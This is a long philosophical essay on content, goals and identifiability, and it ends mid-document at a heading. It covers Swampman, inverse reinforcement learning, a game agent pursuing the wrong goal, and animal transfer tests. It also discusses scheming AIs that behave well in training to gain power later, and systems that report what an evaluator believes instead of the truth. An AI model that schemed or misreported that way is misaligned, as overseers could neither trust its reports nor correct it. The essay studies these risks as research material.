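If content depends on history, a creature with no history has no thoughts with content. Davidson accepted this in 1987, when he imagined that lightning destroys him beside a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Davidson held that Swampman recognises nobody and means nothing by its words, because it has never met these people or learned those words.

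Many philosophers find this incredible, and they use the case against Millikan, Neander, Papineau and Dretske. Swampman would dodge a car and answer a question about horses exactly as Davidson would, so it seems odd to deny that he sees the car or thinks about horses. Supporters of these theories reply that they are trying to discover what thoughts are, as chemists discovered what water is, and that being able to recognise thoughts in everyday life does not make us experts on what they are. They add that a fair test would use creatures that exist, all of which have histories.

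Other theories give Swampman some content. Fodor's theory refers only to present causes, so Swampman can think about horses from the start. According to Artiga (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz hoped to solve the problem by considering what would cause a concept in nearby possible situations. But Prinz also required that the right sort of thing caused the concept to form, an idea he took from Dretske's learning period, so his theory still depends on history. On Shea's theory, functions can come from an individual's learning as well as from evolution. A new Swampman therefore represents nothing, but he could begin to represent things once success and failure had started to shape his behaviour.

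### Functions in trained networks

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that Swampman matters especially for artificial systems, since language models did not evolve biologically, and it recommends Shea's theory for that reason. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training is a form of artificial selection, so language models could meet the functional condition on representation. On this view, a trained network is not a Swampman, and neither is a copy of it, because people made the copy from settings that training had selected.

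Functional theories may apply better to training than to evolution. Fodor doubted that natural selection could have shaped anything as detailed as an individual representation in the brain. Neural network training adjusts every parameter according to its effect on the score, so his doubt doesn't apply there.

It is harder to say whose purpose the resulting function serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the selection process must not depend on anyone's intentions, or the theory will explain content in terms of content. The procedure that adjusts a network is mechanical, but people chose the score. Davidson would say that the purpose is theirs, as he said of the heat-seeking missile. A defender can reply that the theory is not circular if the trainers' own thoughts got their content from evolution and learning. That is a good answer to the circularity objection, but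 the network's standard of success would still have come from its trainers.

Language models also raise Davidson's distance problem, because developers first train them to predict the next word of a text. A state that helps a model continue stories about horses correlates with the word "horse", and with actual horses only through what people write about them. If the benefit is correct prediction, the state's function might be only to indicate which words are coming. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* appeals to evidence that models trained on the moves of a board game represent the position on the board. The earlier moves determine the position, so a state that correlates with one also correlates with the other. But whether the next move is legal depends on the position, which gives Millikan or Shea a reason to say that the state represents the board.

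Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), adapt functional theories to explain how a state of an artificial system could describe a thing as being a certain way. They mention the worry that behaviour and history are not enough to make content determinate. Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), are more confident, and say that philosophers of cognitive science largely agree about the main factors that give internal states content. People who agree that causes and functions matter can still disagree about which cause or function decides a case, as in the dispute about the frog.

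*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) doubts that a network's internal states represent things merely because they record statistical patterns in its training text. It proposes testing whether the model follows the content or the statistics when the two lead to different results. It cites work from 2024 in which language models were sensitive to wording and order rather than logical structure. Those models are long out of date, and the paper does not claim to prove that language models lack representations.

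### The coin and the wall

Suppose that, in the video game whose training levels always had a coin at the end, the coin always lay against a wall and the agent was rewarded only for touching the coin. The trained agent has an internal state that occurs near the end of a level and steers the agent forward. When a tester moves the coin, the state occurs only near the wall, and the agent runs past the coin to the wall. The theories disagree about what the state represents.

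| Theory | What the state represents | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's learning period | No single answer | In training it carried the information that a coin was there and also that a wall was there |
| Asymmetric dependence | The wall | Coins set it off only when they lay against a wall |
| Dretske's later theory | No single answer | It indicated the coin by indicating the wall, as the magnet indicates safe water by indicating the field |
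| Millikan | The coin | Only touching the coin brought the reward |
| Neander | The wall | Training kept it as a response to how the wall looks |
| Shea | Probably the coin | Its correlation with the wall helped only because the coin was there |

Dretske tried to choose between such candidates by taking the most specific information a state carries. This does not help here, because the coin and the wall always appeared together in training, so neither piece of information was more specific than the other. Millikan's theory favours the coin over the wall, but for a reason that might also favour "whatever brings a reward" over the coin, just as she holds that a frog's signal represents food rather than flies.

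The same disagreement arises about the agent's goal. David Papineau holds that the content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured it. Training rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, so on this view, if the agent has a desire at all, it wants the coin. One objection is that a person may want sex and not babies, even if selection favoured the desire because it led to babies. Similarly, the agent may not want the coin, even if training strengthened its behaviour because it led to the coin.

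The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented an animal in almost the same position as the agent. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state represents a place free of snorf, and she accepts this result. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join the crowd. The kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

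The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan by saying that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see a sunrise. That would make the behaviour look sensible, but it gives the wrong prediction about the flag. "Red" and "wall" are more useful descriptions for predicting where the kimu or the game agent will go next. Millikan's supporters can agree, since they use "content" to mean what a state is supposed to indicate, not what triggers it.

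Millikan's view also allows two identical networks to represent different things. A second team's program might reward touching the wall, in levels where the agent always touches the coin and the wall at the same moment. The two programs would then give rewards at the same times. If both teams began with the same network and the same sequence of levels, training would produce the same weights. For Millikan, the state would represent the coin in one network and the wall in the other. For Fodor, it would represent the same thing in both, because their present dispositions are the same. Someone who accepted Millikan's view could tell the networks apart by reading the reward code, but both agents would still run past the coin when a tester moved it.

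## Mathematical results on recovering a goal from behaviour

Someone who has access only to a finished agent, and not to its reward code or training, can still try to infer its goal from its behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the mathematical study of this task. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and searches for the reward functions under which that policy would be the best one. In this field, a reward function describes what the agent is pursuing, whether or not anyone used that function in training. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using the method to teach a machine a skill by letting it watch an expert, and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

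### A coin at the end of a corridor

In a simple example, a corridor has five cells, numbered from left to right, with a coin in cell 5. At each step an agent moves one cell left or right, except that a step left from cell 1 leaves it in cell 1. The level ends when the agent reaches cell 5. The discount factor is 0.9, so a point earned one step later is worth nine-tenths as much. An observer sees that the agent always walks right, whichever cell it starts from.

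The table shows the points for each move under four reward functions, and the discounted totals for an agent that starts in cell 1.

| | Reach the coin | Reach cell 5 | Zero | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Right, from 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Right, from 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Right, from 4 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, from 4 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
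| Left, from 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Left, from 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Left, against the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Total for always walking right | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 | −3.271 |
| Total for never reaching cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

An agent that wants the coin collects its point on the fourth move, when it is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Every other policy takes longer or never reaches the coin, so walking right is the best policy. The same calculation applies to an agent that wants to reach cell 5 and doesn't care about coins. With zero reward everywhere, all policies are equally good, so walking right is still optimal.

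Walking right is still the best policy under the shaped reward, even though that reward gives points for moving left and takes them away for most moves to the right. After discounting, an agent that walks right loses 3.271 points in total. An agent that stood against the wall for ever would lose 0.4 points at every step, which adds up to 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 4 points after discounting.

If a tester now moves the coin to cell 1 and starts the agent in cell 3, an agent that wants the coin should go left, and one that wants to reach cell 5 should go right. The agent's behaviour while the coin was in cell 5 doesn't show which way it will go.

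### Rewards that explain everything

Ng and Russell described the complete set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They assumed that the agent behaves optimally and that the observer knows what each action leads to. Oh derives their condition in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The action the policy takes must always lead to a position at least as valuable as any other action would. A position's value is the reward for being there plus the discounted reward the policy will collect afterwards. In the corridor, the cell on the agent's right must always be worth at least as much as the cell on its left.

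Many rewards meet this condition. For example, an observer could add a bonus of up to about 0.21 for stepping onto cell 4, and walking right would remain the best policy. With a larger bonus, the agent would do better to move back and forth between cells 3 and 4 for ever. Zero reward meets the condition for every policy in every environment, because all positions are then worth the same. An observer who accepts any reward that fits can explain all behaviour by supposing that the agent has no goal.

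To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, which rules out a reward that is zero everywhere. They also added a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In the corridor, these preferences favour a single reward at the right-hand end. The preferences are sensible guesses about what goals are like, similar to a learner's bias towards simple rules, but they do not help to decide between the coin and the cell.

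### Differences that never show

The shaped reward comes from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. They asked which extra rewards a trainer can add, for instance to encourage progress, without changing the best policy. They found that she can give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add the following amount whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount factor:

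F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

In the table, the potentials of cells 1 to 4 are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the potential is 0 once the level is over. The step from cell 1 to cell 2 therefore adds 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3. Along any route, the amount the agent gains for entering a cell cancels the amount it loses for leaving it. Only the potential of the starting cell is left, so every route from cell 1 scores 4 points less than before, and the ranking of the routes does not change.

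The theorem holds whatever the actions lead to, provided that the discount factor stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form would, in some environment, make the agent choose a worse policy as judged by the original reward.

An agent with the shaped reward and an agent that wants the coin therefore have the same best policies in every environment. It is hard to see what would make their goals different. The two goals are more like one temperature given on two scales, which is how Ludwig described rival interpretations of a dog's belief. "Reach the coin" and "reach cell 5", however, are different goals, since a tester can tell them apart by moving the coin.

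In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. For each kind of data, such as an expert's demonstrations or someone's comparisons between pairs of routes, they described which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same. They also described which changes would make no difference to the ways people use a reward function. The ambiguity is harmless if every change that the data cannot reveal also makes no difference to the intended use.

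*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains the idea using a function *f* that maps a reward to behaviour. If the true reward is R\*, a reasonable learning method will learn a reward R with *f*(R) = *f*(R\*), but it could be any such reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of someone who wants to compute an optimal policy. For that purpose, any reward with the same optimal policies as R\* is good enough. The shaped reward meets this condition, but zero reward does not, because it gives a new robot no incentive to go anywhere. "Reach cell 5" meets it as long as the coin stays in cell 5.

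The kind of agent also affects what the observer can learn. A perfect agent in cell 4 always goes right, whether the coin is worth one point or ten. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. Under the usual formula with randomness set to one, it goes right from cell 4 about 55 per cent of the time if the coin is worth one point, 87 per cent if it is worth ten, and 50 per cent if the reward is zero, so the observer can use the frequency of its mistakes to infer how much the coin is worth to it. With the shaped reward it would go right exactly as often as with the one-point coin, so the observer could not tell those two rewards apart even from its mistakes. The mistakes would not help the observer tell whether the agent's goal is the coin or cell 5 either.

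### When the observer does not know how rational the agent is

Mistakes are informative only if the observer knows how the agent makes them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, did not assume that the observer knows this. They modelled an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes her forgetfulness and bad habits as well as her intelligence. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

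An observer who may choose the planner freely can therefore attribute any goal to the agent in the corridor. The agent could want the coin and plan perfectly, but it could equally hate the coin and plan so badly that it always picks the action that serves its goal worst, or want nothing and walk right out of habit. Similarly, the network with one wrong sum could be described as adding imperfectly or as computing an unusual function perfectly.

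Preferring the simplest account of an agent's behaviour does not reliably identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Any account that fits the agent must contain enough information to produce its policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. An account in which the agent wants nothing and its planner is simply the policy adds only a few lines to that program, so it is almost as short as any account can be. The same holds if the agent is a perfect planner that wants to do exactly what it does, or a perfectly bad planner that wants the opposite.

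A true account of a person would probably be longer, because it would describe her preferences and her biases separately. It would therefore imply what she would do if she planned better, which her behaviour alone does not show. Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this last step without proving it, but it is plausible. They concluded that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make, and that neither behaviour nor simplicity can supply them.

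Davidson held that interpreting a creature means assuming it is largely rational, so he would have dismissed the possibility that an agent hates coins yet always walks up to them. An engineer has another reason to dismiss it. Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, so a trained agent is unlikely to be bad at getting what it wants in situations like those it trained in. This is a good reason, but it is based on the agent's history rather than its policy.

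### What more environments can reveal

Observing an agent in several environments can rule out goals that fit its behaviour in a single one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an experimenter who can change what each action leads to and watch the agent again. They proved that if the experimenter can make any such change, a small number of experiments can recover the reward function as fully as behaviour can reveal it. They assumed that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that its reward function stays the same.

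The principle is the same as in Ramsey's bets. Suppose one lever takes the agent to cell 3, and another takes it to cell 5 with some probability and otherwise to cell 1. The experimenter raises the probability until the agent switches levers, and so learns how much it values cell 3 compared with the other two. If each experiment halves the range of possible answers, ten experiments narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size.

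Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that receive an extra reward for randomness in their choices (entropy regularisation). They proved that an observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to an added constant, from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or from its behaviour in one environment under two different discount factors.

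The corridor example suggests why changing the discount factor helps. The shaped reward in the table contains the number 0.9, so its extra terms cancel only for an agent that discounts at 0.9. Suppose an agent with the same table of points has a discount factor of 0.5 and starts in cell 4. If it steps right, it gets 0 points. If it walks to the left-hand wall and stays there, it gets 0.8 + 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.1 = 1.2 points, so it goes left. An agent that wants the coin walks right at either discount factor, so behaviour at 0.5 distinguishes the two rewards, which behaviour at 0.9 cannot do.

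These theorems help only if the experimenter varies the features that distinguish the possible goals. If the coin always stays in cell 5, she cannot learn whether the agent wants the coin or the cell, whatever levers she installs and however impatient she makes the agent. She has to vary the coin's position too, which gives 25 combinations of agent and coin positions instead of five cells. The coin may also always be yellow and lie against a wall, and she has to think of those features before she can test whether they matter to the agent.

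The assumption of a constant reward function may also fail. It suits an agent with one stable goal, but a trained network might instead have learned a collection of habits, some of which take over in unfamiliar surroundings. The experimenter would then find either that no single reward function fits the network's behaviour in all the environments, or that one fits her experiments so far but not the next one.

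### Limits on prediction

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed that an agent acts on an internal model of the world. Several such models usually fit the agent's past behaviour, so the paper derives bounds on its choices in a new environment. No method that relies on behaviour alone can predict those choices more precisely than the bounds allow.

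Suppose two agents want a coin they cannot see, and a lamp always shines at the end of the corridor where the coin lies. One agent believes that the coin's position controls the lamp. The other believes that the lamp controls where the coin appears. Both walk towards the lamp throughout training. If a tester then switches the lamp by hand, and the agents know it, only the agent that thinks the lamp controls the coin will follow it. The agents have the same goal and the same record, so an observer must know what they believe to predict what they will do. The observer can still predict an action with confidence when all the models that fit an agent's record imply that action.

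Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, note that Bellot and his co-authors allowed only mistaken goals that stay correlated with the intended goal in new situations. Their own paper drops that restriction. It defines a training environment as *ambiguous* between two goals if the goals have the same optimal policies in every situation that training includes. The corridor is ambiguous between the coin and cell 5, but not between the coin and zero reward, since zero reward makes every policy optimal. Two goals *diverge substantially* if, in some situation, every policy that is best for one is very bad for the other.

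The paper's first lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges substantially from it, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof considers an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent also behaves optimally in training by the standard of the intended goal, so the method may produce it. Because the goals diverge, the agent will fail badly at the intended goal somewhere outside training.

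The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that training may produce any agent that does well. Friedl and colleagues define this assumption partly by what the developers know. They count a training method as indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. A real training method has an inductive bias and might almost always produce an agent with the intended goal, but the lemma would still apply if the developers did not know this. The lemma shows that developers cannot be certain an agent has the intended goal just because it behaved well in training. It does not give the probability that the agent has the wrong goal.

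Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study honesty. Suppose an engineer trains a system to report whether pieces of code are correct. The system could learn to report the truth or to report what the engineer would believe. As long as she judges every training example correctly, both goals lead to the same answers in training. They lead to different answers when code has a fault too subtle for her to notice, which is when she most needs the system's help. The lemma implies that the system may then report that the faulty code is correct, as she would have believed anyway.

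The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict. Suppose she always overlooks one type of fault. The training cases now separate the two goals, but they favour the wrong one, because a system that reports the fault loses points. Friedl and colleagues prove, under further assumptions about the environment, that every system that is optimal in such training will give the evaluator's answer even when its information shows that answer to be wrong. Random slips do less harm, since the system's best prediction of her answer may still match its best estimate of the truth.

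### From many goals to a likely wrong goal

None of these theorems gives the probability that a trained agent has an unintended goal. The best-known attempt to fill that gap is the *counting argument* from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well in training because this will help it gain power later, for some purpose of its own. The argument is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since all such goals give it the same reason to behave well for now. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless we learn that training avoids them.

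Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that other researchers trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100,000,000 possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 992 pairs, which leaves 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways of answering the rest. Almost all of these get most of the remaining sums wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would be useless on new sums, but such networks do generalise.

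Networks can represent rules that fit the training cases but fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do this by rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training cases and near chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such networks, although many of them lay close to the one it found, which got 98.5 per cent of new cases right.

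Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we list the possible goals of the agent in the corridor as the coin and cell 5, the coin gets a probability of one half. If we list "cell 5", "the right-hand wall" and "the far end of the corridor" as separate goals, the coin gets one quarter, although nothing about the agent has changed.

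*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a line drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The chance is one third if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, one half if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn. Likewise, nobody can say how probable a goal is without knowing something about how training selects goals.

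In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and other defenders of the counting argument replied that the essay should have counted the programs or network settings that produce each rule, not the rules themselves. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. If a table of the training answers takes up 500 bits, the other 500 can hold anything, so 2⁵⁰⁰ programs memorise. If a procedure for adding takes up 100 bits, the other 900 can hold anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs add. The programs that add outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰. This way of counting favours networks that generalise, as real networks do.

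This answers the parody, but it turns the counting argument into an argument about simplicity. How likely training is to produce the intended goal now depends on whether that goal is among the simplest that fit the training cases. "Go right" is presumably simpler than "find the coin and go to it". As with "green" and "grue", simplicity depends on the vocabulary, which here means whatever a particular network can represent easily. Belrose and Pope object that there is no agreed way to measure this kind of simplicity, and that what researchers know about the biases of networks is evidence against scheming.

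Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a schemer also differs from a network that memorises sums. If a network has learned the wrong rule for sums, adding more training examples can expose the error. A capable schemer would answer those examples correctly too, whatever its goal, in order to pass. More varied training would therefore do much less to narrow down the goals of a schemer than those of an agent that simply pursues its goals. In the coin game, for example, the trainers got an agent that went for the coin once they moved it in a small share of the levels. This reply only applies to systems that can understand their training and plan around it, and it does not show that training produces schemers.

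Carlsmith answered that an argument from ignorance can be reasonable even if it sometimes gives the wrong result. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. It would be odd to feel sure he did not go to a Chinese one. If we then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, this shows that counting failed to predict his choice of entertainment, but tells us little about what he likes to eat. Carlsmith accepts that evidence about which outcomes training actually favours would quickly outweigh any count. The fact that networks generalise well is some evidence of this kind. To apply it to scheming, however, we need to know whether the bias that makes networks good at sums also works against schemers, which may be following a simple rule too.

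Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system has a goal beyond its behaviour. They imagine a hospital's planning system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Avoiding lawsuits is, in a sense, the goal written into the system. Yet if it searched through more plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than one for blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all operations. In their view, attributing a goal to a system summarises how it behaves, and we should predict its behaviour from the examples it learned to imitate.

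The example is a good warning against predicting a system's future behaviour from one of its parts. But the original problem remains even if "wants the coin" is only a summary of behaviour, because we still have to say whether the summary includes walking left when the coin is in cell 1. Belrose and Pope are right that training only needs to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, but those situations may include ones that the training left out.

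In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one critic argued that harmless goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, unless the count included specific information about them. The author replied by comparing training with evolution. Only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA strings that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet intelligent animals with legs are common because natural selection favoured legs. Nobody knows how hard it would be to build a training process that favours harmless goals as reliably. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, but said the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how engineers train these systems.

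## Experiments on animals and people

Psychologists who train animals usually use a *transfer test* to find out which rule an animal has learned. Once the animal responds correctly in training, they show it items it has never seen. To avoid teaching it the answers during the test, they withhold food rewards or count only its first response to each new item. The test is informative only if the possible rules call for different responses to some of the new items.

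### What octopuses notice in a shape

The British psychologist Stuart Sutherland began studying octopus vision in the 1950s. He recalls in *A Theory That Missed the Mark* that he chose the octopus because its eyes and brain evolved from very different structures than those of vertebrates did. He rewarded octopuses for attacking one shape and not another, and inferred what they were noticing from which pairs of shapes they could and could not learn to tell apart.

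*Cognitive Abilities in Malawi Cichlids (Pseudotropheus sp.)* summarises experiments in which octopuses readily learned to tell an upright rectangle from one lying on its side, but could not tell a rectangle leaning to the right from one leaning to the left. If the octopuses measured the angle of a shape, both tasks should have been easy, because the rectangles in each pair are at right angles to each other.

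Sutherland proposed that the octopus compares how far a shape extends vertically and horizontally. We can imitate this by drawing the shapes on squared paper and counting the filled squares in each row and column. An upright bar four squares tall fills four squares in one column, and a horizontal bar of the same length fills one square in each of four columns. A diagonal line fills one square in every row and every column, whichever way it leans, so an animal with only these counts could not tell the two diagonals apart.

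Octopuses could tell a "U" from an upside-down "U", but had difficulty when the two "U"s lay on their sides, one opening to the left and the other to the right. The row and column counts alone don't explain this difference, because turning a "U" upside down reverses the order of the row counts just as turning a sideways "U" round reverses the order of the column counts. Sutherland's account therefore needs the extra assumption that octopuses keep track of up and down better than left and right.

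An octopus can also score well without having learned anything. *A Review of Simultaneous Visual Discrimination as a Method of Training Octopuses* (Boal, 1996) describes an octopus that, after training, chose an upright rectangle over a flat one 92 per cent of the time. The experimenters then moved the same shapes up and down in front of six other octopuses, which they rewarded at random. These octopuses chose the upright rectangle in 21 of 22 trials, but when the shapes moved from side to side, they chose the flat one in 18 of 21. Octopuses apparently prefer to attack things that move lengthwise, which could explain the trained animal's score.

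One remedy is to train animals against their preference. Muntz, Sutherland and Young (1962), in *Simultaneous Shape Discrimination in Octopus After Removal of the Vertical Lobe*, found that untrained octopuses attacked a white square rather than a black one in 35 of 42 trials. They gave four octopuses sardine for attacking the black square and an electric shock for attacking the white one. These four ended up choosing black about 92 per cent of the time.

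The same paper reports an experiment with Davidson's pair of letters, a white "V" and a white "W" turned on its side. Muntz and colleagues wanted to know whether octopuses would still remember their training after part of the brain was removed, so they tested them on the shapes they had already seen. Before surgery, eight octopuses chose correctly in 62 of 80 trials. Two days after surgery, in tests without food or shocks, they still did better than chance as a group. Because the shapes were familiar, the octopuses might therefore have been counting points or noticing which way the open end faced. Boal adds that the published results give no evidence that the animals improved with training, so even a preference for one shape is hard to rule out.

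Boal also suspected that octopuses pick up cues from the person holding the shapes. When barriers kept her and the octopuses from seeing each other until the animals had chosen, none of the four learned which of two kinds of shell to choose. But octopuses in an earlier study had improved from about 55 to 90 per cent correct with a motor moving the shapes, so cues from the experimenter's hand do not fully explain the learning.

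Modern equipment can introduce new cues that an animal could learn instead of the intended one. *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* (2017) used black rectangles of equal area on a computer screen, which made size useless as a cue. But octopuses can see the polarisation of light, and the screen may have produced differences in polarisation that the experimenters could not see.

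### Pigeons that looked for people

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained five pigeons with more than 1,200 colour slides. A hungry pigeon could get food by pecking at a key only when the slide showed a person. The people were near or far away, clothed or naked, and often half hidden behind trees or cars, so no single outline or colour marked them all. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) report that the birds learned quickly and also responded correctly to new slides.

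New slides matter because a pigeon could have memorised the old ones. If half of 50 new slides show people, a pigeon that had only memorised the old slides and guessed on the new ones would get 40 or more right less than once in 80,000 attempts.

Pigeons may well memorise their training pictures. In 1984 William Vaughan and Sharon Greene trained pigeons on 320 slides, divided at random into 160 that brought food and 160 that did not (Cook, Levison and colleagues, 2005). No feature separated the two sets, so the birds had to learn the slides one by one. They did, and still performed well after two years without seeing them. Joël Fagot and Robert Cook later estimated that a pigeon can memorise between 800 and 1,200 pictures.

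A pigeon might also use memory to sort new slides, by storing every training slide and treating a new one like the stored slide it most resembles. This rule picks out its own set of pictures, those that look more like a stored picture with a person than like one without. It would usually give the right answer, because slides of people tend to resemble one another. Correct responses to new slides therefore rule out rote memory, but not memory combined with a sense of similarity.

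To test whether pigeons rely on resemblance to remembered slides, an experimenter can show them two pictures of the same scene, one with a person and one without, which will resemble any remembered slide about equally. In a later experiment, pigeons chose correctly between pictures that were identical except for a human figure. They also coped with upside-down pictures. These results count against a rule based on the overall look of the scene, although a pigeon might still use some part of the figure, such as a patch of skin.

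According to *Avian Visual Cognition*, pigeons often sort pictures by specific details that have nothing to do with the category the experimenter had in mind. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) trained pigeons to separate drawings of birds from drawings of mammals, then showed them chimeras that combined parts of both. The pigeons had reduced the categories to a few visual features, mainly the direction the animal's body pointed.

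A pigeon that responds to all the slides showing people, and to no others, may still not see them as pictures of people. *Picture perception in birds* examines whether birds see objects in pictures as we do. Colour film reproduces colours for the human eye, which has three types of colour receptor. Pigeons have more types and can see ultraviolet light, so a photograph of a woman may not look much like a woman to them. If the pigeon has learned a concept, it might apply to certain patterns on a screen but not to actual people. An experimenter could test this by training the bird on slides and then showing it real people and empty rooms.

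### A monkey and a slice of watermelon

D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, trained seven capuchin monkeys with slides of people and slides without people. After training on 20 to 100 examples, all seven responded correctly to new slides significantly more often than chance the first time they saw them. Three of the monkeys then did well on slides from a different collection. Most experimenters would have taken this as good evidence that the monkeys had the concept of a person.

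D'Amato and Van Sant also looked at which slides the monkeys got wrong. When a slide without people contained a reddish patch, such as a slice of watermelon, the monkeys tended to respond as if it showed a person. Many of the slides of people also contained such patches. The table shows how three possible rules apply to four kinds of picture.

| Picture | "Person" | "Red patch" | "Person or red patch" |
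|---|---|---|---|
| Person, with a red patch | yes | yes | yes |
| Landscape, no red patch | no | no | no |
| Slice of watermelon | no | yes | yes |
| Person in black and white | yes | no | yes |

The watermelon separates "person" from the other two rules. To separate those two, an experimenter needs a picture of a person with no red in it. If the monkeys ignored people in black-and-white pictures but responded to the watermelon, "red patch" would fit their behaviour best of the three rules.

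The response to the watermelon, like the robot's choice of a blue ball, could be a mistake. A monkey with the concept of a person might use redness as a sign that a person is present. Showing the monkey more watermelons would not show whether it has the concept, but observing whether it corrected itself, as Allen's criteria require, would help.

If the monkeys passed both tests, by ignoring the watermelon and responding to people in black and white, that would rule out "red patch" and "person or red patch". They might still be using "upright shape with two arms", which a scarecrow could test, or "has a face", which a person seen from behind could test. Each test eliminates the rival concepts it was designed for and perhaps some others, but no finite set of tests eliminates them all.

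To predict an animal's behaviour well, experimenters need to rule out only those alternative rules fitting the training cases that its species is likely to learn, and people are not always good at guessing which those are. In 49 sessions, pigeons failed to learn to sort 80 patterns by whether a dot lay inside or outside a closed curve, a rule that seems obvious to us. After training in which the inside of the curve was first bright red and then gradually darker, they applied the rule to new patterns only to a limited extent.

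The features an animal uses to generalise can also depend on what kind of thing it thinks it has found. Santos et al. (2001) found that rhesus monkeys that had learned an unfamiliar object was edible relied more on its colour than its shape when generalising to other objects. This is a sensible bias for food, because biting into a piece of fruit changes its shape but not its colour. An experimenter who tested these monkeys only with new shapes might wrongly conclude that they would accept almost anything as food.

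### The shape bias in children

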